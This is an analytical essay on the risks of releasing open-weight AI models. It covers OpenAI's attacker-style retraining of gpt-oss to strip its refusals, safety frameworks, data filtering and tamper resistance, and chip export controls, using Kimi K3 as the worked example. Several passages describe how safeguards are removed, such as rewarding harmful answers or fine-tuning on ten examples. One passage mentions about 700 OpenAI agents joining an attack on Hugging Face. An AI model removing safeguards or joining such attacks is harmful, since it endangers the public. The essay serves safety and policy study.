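A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how others use them, so it has to look for dangers before release. OpenAI did this with unusual care for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. It trained the larger one to be as harmful as possible and measured the result. Part of its case for publishing was that other companies had already released similarly capable models.

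### Training a model to do harm

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, argue that this measures only the model as released, when an attacker can retrain it. They therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves, as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

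OpenAI first removed gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding the model for answering harmful requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. To improve the model's biology skills, OpenAI trained it with a web browser on biology questions and on laboratory protocols in which o3, another OpenAI model, had planted errors. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which a player must break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text.

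OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's safety policy, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Only the second answer depends on competitors, because each open model they publish can change it.

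The team compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model, and with three open ones: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how for creating a threat | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
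| Long written answers on the stages of an attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 |

The retrained model scored above the experts' estimated 20% on the long written answers, which the released version had refused to give. It scored below a good expert's 54% at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its internal safety advisory group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was below High too.

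Training gpt-oss for hacking improved its performance very little. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and remained below o3's. Neither model succeeded on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably alert someone.

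Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, not because it lacked hacking skill. A later model that was better at long tasks would therefore be a better hacker, even if nobody had trained it to hack.

The team may not have brought out all of gpt-oss's abilities. They had fairly little training data, used simple tools and did not restore the dangerous texts that OpenAI had filtered out. But few attackers in 2025 had training methods as good as OpenAI's, so the conclusion that gpt-oss was below High seems sound for its time. The comparison with open models is less certain, because OpenAI retrained only its own model. Retrained versions of Kimi K2 or R1 would probably have scored higher too, which would have made gpt-oss look like less of an advance.

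### When an equal model is already free

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. If 20 of 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed with what they have now, and 21 would succeed once a new model is released, the marginal risk is one extra success.

The argument for publishing is that anyone who wants to misuse a model can already download Kimi K2. If gpt-oss is no better for misuse, publishing it does not help them, and it gives honest users another model to choose from. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026 for lifting the order against Fable.

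How much risk an open release adds depends on what attackers can already get from other models. If one to three labs are far ahead and none of them publishes its weights, nearly everything a released frontier model can do is new to attackers. If many labs have comparable closed models, the added risk depends on how well those models' filters work. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3. If filters stop most attackers, this comparison makes an open release look safer than it is. If near-frontier weights are already public, a similar model is almost always available for comparison, so a test of marginal risk alone will rarely stop a release.

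The models available for comparison can also change within weeks. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis of gpt-oss, so SecureBio's results include only R1 for comparison. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss before Kimi K2 came out, the same weights would have been a somewhat bigger advance over the open models available then.

### Small steps, and cheaper models

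Small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a score of 80 on some test marks real danger, the best open model scores 50, and developers agree to publish only models that score at most three points above the best open one. Ten releases in a row can take open models to 80 without anyone breaking the agreement. Some of OpenAI's scores were uncertain by several points, so a three-point step might not even look like an increase. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

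Open models' hacking ability has since grown in roughly this way, with no single release accounting for all of the increase. gpt-oss failed on every simulated network, GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 were more capable, and GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits.

Competing labs can also use each other's expected releases to justify their own. Suppose labs A and B each have a model that scores 60, when the best open model scores 50. Either release alone would raise the best open score by ten points. But if A expects B to publish next month, A can argue that its release only brings the danger forward by a month, and B can say the same about A. Both then publish, although each might have held back if it had been sure the other would too.

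Two models with the same score are not always equally dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at scores, and that one model might also be easier to run or retrain than another. This matters for gpt-oss, which has about 120 billion weights, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion. A group that could never afford the hardware for Kimi K2 might be able to afford it for gpt-oss. The lower hardware requirement is much of gpt-oss's appeal to honest users, but it is also a risk that the comparison leaves out.

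One remedy for the small steps is a fixed baseline. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a threshold for help with new biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts. The baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so later releases by other companies do not make a new model look harmless.

But once somebody has published a dangerous model, a fixed baseline would stop every other developer from releasing an equally capable one, even though criminals already have the first. A fixed baseline makes most sense for deciding whether anyone should be the first to publish a model with a dangerous ability. For later developers, marginal risk is a fair test if it also accounts for cost and ease of use.

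### Company policies that depend on competitors

Companies reason similarly when they decide what safeguards their closed models need. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. The framework dates from April 2025 and still seems to be current, since in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

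Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause when it appeared. The conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but the condition about overall risk is itself a test of marginal risk, which gets easier to pass as competitors get more careless. The requirement to be stricter than the least careful developer is also easy to meet.

Google DeepMind made a related point about weight security when it revised its framework in February 2025. One company's precautions against theft do much less for society, it argued, if other developers do not take them too. (It has revised the framework again since.)

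Anthropic has changed its policy the most. In the original version, it committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In version 3.4, in force since July and apparently the latest, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

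Anthropic promises to delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. The first condition is unlikely to be met when several labs are close together, and the second fails if even one competitor with such a model cannot make that case.

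These conditions began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

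With OpenAI close behind, neither promise seems to have required this. The policy also lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks best, but a company can reverse a voluntary pause whenever it likes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay about the pause, proposes principles for legislation, which would bind competitors as well.

Anthropic also makes its recommendation on weight security depend on other developers. For models that automate AI research, it recommends that the industry aim for roughly SL4, with security that would stop the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". A binding agreement between American and Chinese labs could reduce the security each needs, provided each trusted the other to keep it and no attacker with a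 state's resources remained outside it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares 12 company policies, several of which measure risk relative to competitors. This could let standards weaken across the industry. All 12 policies scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. A company without such a limit has little to stop it from lowering its standards when its competitors do.

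### Protections inside published weights

Some protections are part of the weights, so they remain after publication. The most promising is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text from which they had removed material useful for biological threats. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, about as much text as 2,000 books. Safeguards added after training were far less resistant. Filtering did not harm the models' other abilities.

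Filtering has limits, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt, so a model that searches the web could find some of what its developer left out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers do not yet know which texts produce which abilities, so a developer cannot be sure what to remove.

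Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's above-chance score on a test of harmful abilities fell by a third. On a test where guessing scores 25%, that could mean a fall from 55% to 45%.

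OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training and saw no substantial effect when it compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. The remaining data may still be enough for a model to learn the same facts.

Filtering training data is also harder for hacking than for biology. A developer can leave out papers on making viruses more dangerous and still have a good general assistant. But finding flaws in software takes much the same knowledge as writing or repairing it, and customers want a model that can program.

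Tamper resistance means training a model so that removing its safeguards costs nearly as much as training it again. Developers can't rely on this yet. Tse and colleagues cite an attack on "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored the knowledge. Such safeguards can also look more durable in tests than they are, because one that withstands one attack may fail against another.

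In a newer approach, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models to store different kinds of dangerous knowledge in separate modules, which a developer can switch off (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). One such model behaved roughly like several models, each trained with a different kind of data filtered out. A developer could, for example, publish a model without its virology module and give the full version only to approved laboratories.

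The largest model that Roland and colleagues tested had 5 billion weights, and Anthropic, which took part in the work, had not used the method in its products. If the method works at full scale, the missing module will also be worth stealing. It would probably be much smaller than the whole model, so a cap on outgoing data would protect it less well.

### Tests and tiers before publication

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release models in tiers. Developers would share more capable models under suitable conditions once they had shown that the models were safe, and would restrict or withhold them if there was a credible threat of misuse.

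Tse and colleagues, from Z.ai and the AI safety and governance organisation Concordia AI, describe such a system in more detail. In their green zone, a developer publishes the weights, but only if the risk is acceptable even from versions that other people have altered. In the yellow zone, it limits access, for instance to approved researchers, or offers the model through an API while it considers publishing. In the red zone, it holds the model back. They also want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because many more people can modify it without supervision.

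However, the framework also adjusts the amount of testing to how close a model is to the best closed ones, and models well below them need only light checks, so competitors affect the result here too. A model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would need thorough testing now but much less once the closed labs had moved well ahead, although a typical hospital's computers might be no safer by then. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether small increases have added up.

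The framework gives GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.ai released the model before the framework came out, but it is hard to see how the published version, with its hacking ability and weak safeguards, could have met the condition for the green zone.

The results of testing before publication also depend on what kind of attacker the testers assume. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants developers to write down the attacker's skills, money, organisation and available time beforehand. Otherwise a developer could get a reassuring result by assuming a weak attacker. OpenAI largely specified these details in advance for gpt-oss. But Zhang quotes the researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

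No one can test every altered version, either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that thousands of models already need checking and that simulating attacks on each is expensive. A skilled team could make a harmless model dangerous and publish it for people who could not have altered it themselves. Under the European Union's code of practice, someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks becomes responsible for it as its provider, but a criminal group is unlikely to identify itself.

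### If one developer stays outside

The value of an agreement to withhold dangerous open models depends on how far the best developer outside it lags behind. Suppose eight developers can build open models near the frontier. Seven agree to test their models and withhold any that would give attackers serious help, and the eighth ignores the agreement. If the seven first have such a model in January and the eighth has one in July, the agreement delays publication by six months. If the eighth has one in February, the delay is only one month. The agreement might lengthen the lag somewhat, because the eighth developer could no longer learn from the others' newest weights.

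A six-month delay would help much more against hacking than against a new virus. Once the eighth developer has published its model, the other seven can argue that their own models add little to what is already available. If they all had a clause like OpenAI's, they could relax their safeguards, and the least careful developer would, after a short delay, have set the standard for everyone. The seven could still do some good by holding back models that were better than the eighth's or much cheaper to run.

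Governments can make it harder for developers to avoid safety testing. According to Tse and colleagues, the European Union already requires developers of the most capable open models to evaluate them and test them against attacks. A company that wants European customers has a reason to comply. A company that earns nothing in Europe has much less reason to, and Europeans could still download its model. Hosting sites could refuse untested models, but this would deter casual users more than determined ones.

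Zhang adds that governments recognise restrictions on open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use them. Most of the strongest open models come from China, so the Chinese security review that Cheung and Wang expect would probably matter more than any American rule.

A developer that omits a safeguard also makes it less effective in other developers' models. If only seven of eight open-weight developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data, an attacker will download the eighth's model. The filtering would still prevent some accidental harm. If all eight filtered their data effectively, only closed models would have the dangerous knowledge, and their weights would be more valuable to steal.

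## Training and running Kimi K3: what controls on chips still reach

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, but anyone who wants to use them still needs suitable chips. Compute governance means rules on AI chips, data centres or the amount of computation someone may use. These rules can affect a developer training a model, a competitor distilling it, someone running a stolen or published copy, and someone running a huge number of copies at once.

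These activities need very different amounts of hardware. Kimi K3 is a good worked example because Moonshot has published its weights and most of its design.

### Running one copy

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them at four bits (half a byte) each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's B300, a chip that American companies may not sell to China, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least five B300s (1,400 ÷ 288 ≈ 4.9).

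Six is more realistic. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists the parts that Moonshot left at higher precision, such as the attention layers, which relate each word to the text before it. With these and the scaling factors that the four-bit format requires, the file is probably about 1.6 terabytes. Servers usually hold eight chips, which leaves some 700 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. (A closed model stored this way would also be quicker to steal. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need about 160 days, instead of the 300 days for a three-terabyte file.)

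Users have already made K3 smaller. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* gives the commands for running a version with about 2.5 bits per weight on one eight-chip machine. That version's weights take up roughly 875 gigabytes, or 110 per chip, which would fit on Nvidia's older H200s. Compression this heavy usually makes a model somewhat less capable.

If a B300 rents for $5 an hour, eight of them cost about $29,000 a month. RAND assumes a crime syndicate can spend up to $1 million on one operation, which would rent the eight chips for nearly three years. A syndicate could therefore run K3, or a stolen model of the same size, and might do so without paying by using hacked servers or a stolen credit card. Export controls hardly affect a syndicate in a country where anyone can rent these chips.

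Moonshot's Kimi team (2026) recommends at least 64 chips, but mainly for efficiency. K3 consists largely of 896 small networks, called "experts", and uses only 16 of them for each token. A larger group of chips can keep more of the experts in use. A gang with eight chips could still run K3, but each answer would cost more.

### Running a million agents

The commands for the compressed version let one machine handle up to 128 requests at a time. At 128 agents per machine, a million agents would need about 7,800 machines, with 62,500 chips in total, costing $7.5 million a day. Long tasks use a lot of memory, so each machine might handle far fewer agents, which would raise the cost.

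Moonshot's prices lead to a similar estimate. It charges $15 per million output tokens. If each agent writes a million tokens a day, or about 12 a second, a million agents cost $15 million a day, plus the cost of everything they read. The syndicate's $1 million would last less than two hours.

That many chips would also be hard to hide. At two kilowatts each, including cooling, 62,500 chips would draw 125 megawatts, and the owner of a data centre that size would know who its main customer was. A state could hide them, but a criminal group almost certainly couldn't.

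However, serious harm does not require a million agents. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. On the same assumptions, six machines could run that many copies of K3 for under $6,000 a day. OpenAI's agents were probably better hackers than K3, but the example suggests that agents can break into companies at a scale well below the point where chip controls start to limit deployment.

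### Training a model like K3

A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where an operation is one addition or multiplication. For each token, the computer does about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Only the active parameters count, and K3 uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Kimi.

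The number of training tokens is harder to establish, because Moonshot had not disclosed the training data at launch, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K3's predecessor had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That training therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The table shows the total operations K3 would take with the same number of tokens and with two larger numbers. It assumes that each B300 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

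| Assumed training tokens | Operations | B300 chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1,250 |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | About 2,400 |
| 60 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | About 4,800 |

The formula leaves out failed runs, experiments and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning probably took substantial compute. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes while training and testing the model. But even if the omitted work doubled the largest figure in the table, the total would be about 7.5 × 10²⁵.

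Training K3 therefore takes hundreds of times as many chips as running one copy. The training chips also have to exchange data constantly for months, so they need to be in one place or connected by very fast links, whereas a company serving customers can spread the work over many unconnected sites. These differences make training the easiest of the four activities for a government to notice and restrict.

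### How Moonshot gets its chips

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, which combine B300-generation chips with Nvidia's own processors, and had used other GB300s in Thailand, probably for training (Quartz quotes the post). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American claims "entirely unfounded", according to SiliconANGLE. Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House*, though Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China.

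The two parts of the allegation differ legally. The United States bans sales of such chips to Chinese companies, but renting them abroad was apparently allowed at the time. As late as early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described a loophole that let cloud companies sell computing to Chinese customers. Moonshot could have trained K3 on restricted chips in Thailand without breaking the rules on sales.

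A few days later, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had seen documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. The Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026) valued the servers at 2.2 billion baht, or about $70 million.

At eight chips per server, that is 256 chips. They would make four of the 64-chip groups that Moonshot recommends for serving K3, but would take more than two years to train it on 30 trillion tokens. So even if the documents are genuine, this deal can't explain how Moonshot trained K3. It is consistent with Moonshot needing more chips to serve its customers. Kimi had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked computing power. Tom's Hardware reports in *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*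 that Moonshot's inquiries in Europe were mainly about running models, although it also asked about training clusters.

On 19 November the United States moved to close the rental loophole by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips or around 200 of its B300s. Data centres that work together over a network count as one.

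With 200 B300s, a Chinese company could serve K3 from three groups of 64 chips, but training K3 would take about three years. The company could also rent 200 chips from each of several unconnected data centres and serve customers from all of them, but it could not easily train one model across them. The limit therefore restricts training much more than serving.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

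The rule had an effect almost at once. The week it was announced, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B300) in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot may find the computing power elsewhere, but it had been looking in Thailand, Europe and Indonesia, which suggests that replacing the deal will be hard.

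### Why distillation needs fewer chips

In his July essay on open weights, published by Anthropic, Amodei argues that China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He considers chip controls the most direct way to keep the strongest AI from authoritarian governments, and thinks they would also indirectly reduce misuse by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law.

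Amodei thinks distillation partly gets around the controls on chips, because it takes much less computing than training a model from scratch. He thinks it lets Chinese labs build far better models than their chips would normally allow.

The distillation campaigns against Claude might have produced 33 billion words, or about 44 billion tokens. By the formula for training compute, training K3 on that much text takes about 2.7 × 10²² operations, one seven-hundredth of the compute needed to train it on 30 trillion tokens. Sixty-four B300s could do it in five days. Reinforcement learning with the teacher as a grader takes more compute, because the student has to make many attempts at each task.

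The teacher model's owner supplies the chips that generate its answers, so limiting the distiller's chips does little to restrict distillation itself. The main effect is to make a strong student model hard to train in the first place, and even that effect largely disappears when a lab can download K3 and use it as the student.

### Better methods and smuggled chips

Moonshot says K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computing as K2's did a year earlier. With the same chip supply, Moonshot would therefore have made as much progress as a company using the old methods with 2.5 times as many chips.

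American labs improve their methods too, so chip controls can still keep them ahead. But the risk from a fixed danger, such as a model good enough to help with a pathogen, depends on when a lab reaches that level. If controls leave a lab with a fifth of the computing power it would otherwise have, and its methods become 2.5 times as efficient each year, it reaches any given level about 21 months late (ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.76 years). Open models trail closed ones by much less than that on most tests. Distillation, published research and chips obtained despite the controls probably explain much of the difference.

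Amodei calls chip smuggling "rampant". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American criminal case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could train K3 on 30 trillion tokens in about 100 days.

The smuggled chips may have gone to many different buyers, none of whom could have trained a near-frontier model alone. Still, smuggling a tiny fraction of the world's chip supply could be enough to train one such model. If its developer publishes the weights, everyone else benefits from the smuggled chips.

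Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards places where nobody monitors them, and that countries without large data centres depend on open models. These are reasonable objections to cutting off whole countries, but they are less convincing against limits on the largest training runs, because an organisation that only wants to run or adapt an open model doesn't need thousands of linked chips.

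### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has also tried to control the export of weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combined worldwide licensing of advanced chips with a new control on model weights. It appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* explains that the control extended to some weights produced abroad. The rule also warned American cloud companies to watch for foreign firms that might train an advanced model through an American subsidiary and then transfer the weights to their home country.

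Weights that anyone could freely obtain were exempt from the controls, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. So were the weights of any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. In effect, a company needed a licence only if its closed model had used more than 10²⁶ operations and at least as many as the most advanced published model.

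K3 would not have changed which closed models needed an export licence, because training it probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. But if a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, companies could have exported any closed model trained with less from the United States without a licence. The reasoning is the same as for marginal risk, since an exporting company's foreign rivals could download an equivalent model.

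The weakness is also the same. The developer most willing to publish determines how much the government controls, and that developer could be in China, outside the rule's reach. An American company could even publish a large but mediocre model to free its own better models from licensing.

Comparing models by operations makes this worse. Suppose an open model was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and poor methods, while a closed model was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ and is far better at hacking. The closed model would be exempt even though no comparable model could be downloaded. Conversely, an efficient open model could match a closed one with a tenth of the computing, and the closed model would still need a licence.

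Companies would also have had difficulty applying the exemption. They could classify their own models or ask the bureau to do it, but both options required knowing how much computing was used to train the best open model, which outsiders can only estimate for K3.

The control on weights was never tested in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies 120 days, until mid-May, to comply with most of the rule. That month, under President Trump, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Morrison Foerster, most of the rule, including the control on weights, formally stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the new rule on remote access removed it. The government restricted Fable and Mythos 5 in June 2026 by sending a letter to one company.

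### Why fixed thresholds wear out

If the Diffusion Rule had been in force in 2026, it would not have covered many of the models that people most wanted to protect. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Under the rule, Anthropic could have sent their weights abroad without a licence.

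Kaplan also said that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. A regulator that relied on such estimates could wrongly place a model above the threshold, so it would need the developer's own records.

Better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability, but the threshold stays the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving of this requirement every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would need only about 1.4 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in a year is close to that rate.

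The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and places extra duties on the developer. K3 would fall just below this threshold if it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and well above it if it was trained on 30 trillion. The lower threshold covers more of today's strong models, but it will also become less effective as better methods let developers train such models with less computation.

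Governments could keep lowering the thresholds. If a limit of 10²⁶ operations fell by half every eight months, it would be about 1.6 × 10²⁴ after four years, or half the compute used to train K2. By then it would probably cover many harmless models and far more companies than a regulator could examine closely.

A compute threshold works better as a reason to test a model than as a measure of how dangerous it is. A government can learn of a large training run before the model exists, although it can't test the model's abilities until the model is at least partly trained. But a developer that uses better methods to stay under the threshold will escape notice, so the regulator also needs a rule based on what the finished model can do.

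No threshold on training can prevent small changes to a model that already exists. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Limits on mass deployment also lose their effect over time. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

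If the cost of agents fell at the same rate, a million agents as capable as K3 would cost about $1.2 million a day after one year, $89,000 after two and $6,800 after three. A large criminal group could afford $6,800 a day. The forecast is rough, because prices for answering test questions may fall faster than prices for long tasks. Much of the saving comes from smaller models that match older large ones, so the group would have to switch to a newer open model. By then, defenders would have the same cheap agents and probably better ones.

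### Where limits on chips still help

Chip controls cannot stop criminals from using a single copy of a stolen or published model. Even when only a few labs are near the frontier, criminals have the hardware to run the best models but not the weights. A cloud company cannot easily tell a customer running K3 on one server for fraud from one running it for accounting. Identity checks would deter only some criminals, as they do on hosted models.

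Chip controls have more effect on a state that wants to build the next frontier model. The research and training would take thousands of linked chips, whether the state started from stolen weights, published ones or its own. If near-frontier weights were published, it would no longer need to steal a starting point, but it would still need those chips. In *AI 2027*, a shortage of chips holds DeepCent back even after the theft.

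This use of chip controls still works well when there are many labs, because they all depend on a few chipmakers. According to figures in Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. A lab can refuse to join an agreement on security or publication, but it cannot train a frontier model without a large cluster. If chip sellers and data centres had to report the largest clusters, a government would therefore learn about even an uncooperative lab. Export controls do nothing about careless labs at home, so the United States would need a domestic rule for those.

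Controls on chips can also reach very large deployments. A government could require cloud companies to find out who is renting tens of thousands of chips and why, with little effect on ordinary customers. That would make it harder to run huge numbers of agents in secret, at least until much smaller clusters can do the same work.

Tighter controls could also encourage open releases. A Chinese company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can publish its model and let them run it on their own chips, and Cheung and Wang see a shortage of computing as one reason Chinese companies publish models. The November rule may therefore slow Moonshot's next model but make Moonshot more likely to publish it. That would be a good result for someone who, like Amodei, worries most about which government has the strongest AI, but a worse one for someone who mainly fears criminals using a capable open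 model.

Controls built into chips might eventually distinguish between uses. Gomes proposes chips that prove what kind of job they have run and limit the size of jobs without such proof. Such a chip might let a hospital run K3 but block undeclared training runs. Engineers would have to make the checks hard to bypass, and governments would have to agree on who may see the results without giving anyone a tool for surveillance. Chips already in use would lack these controls and keep working for years. Replacing them would do more to limit training, which takes thousands of chips, than to stop a gang from running the model on eight.
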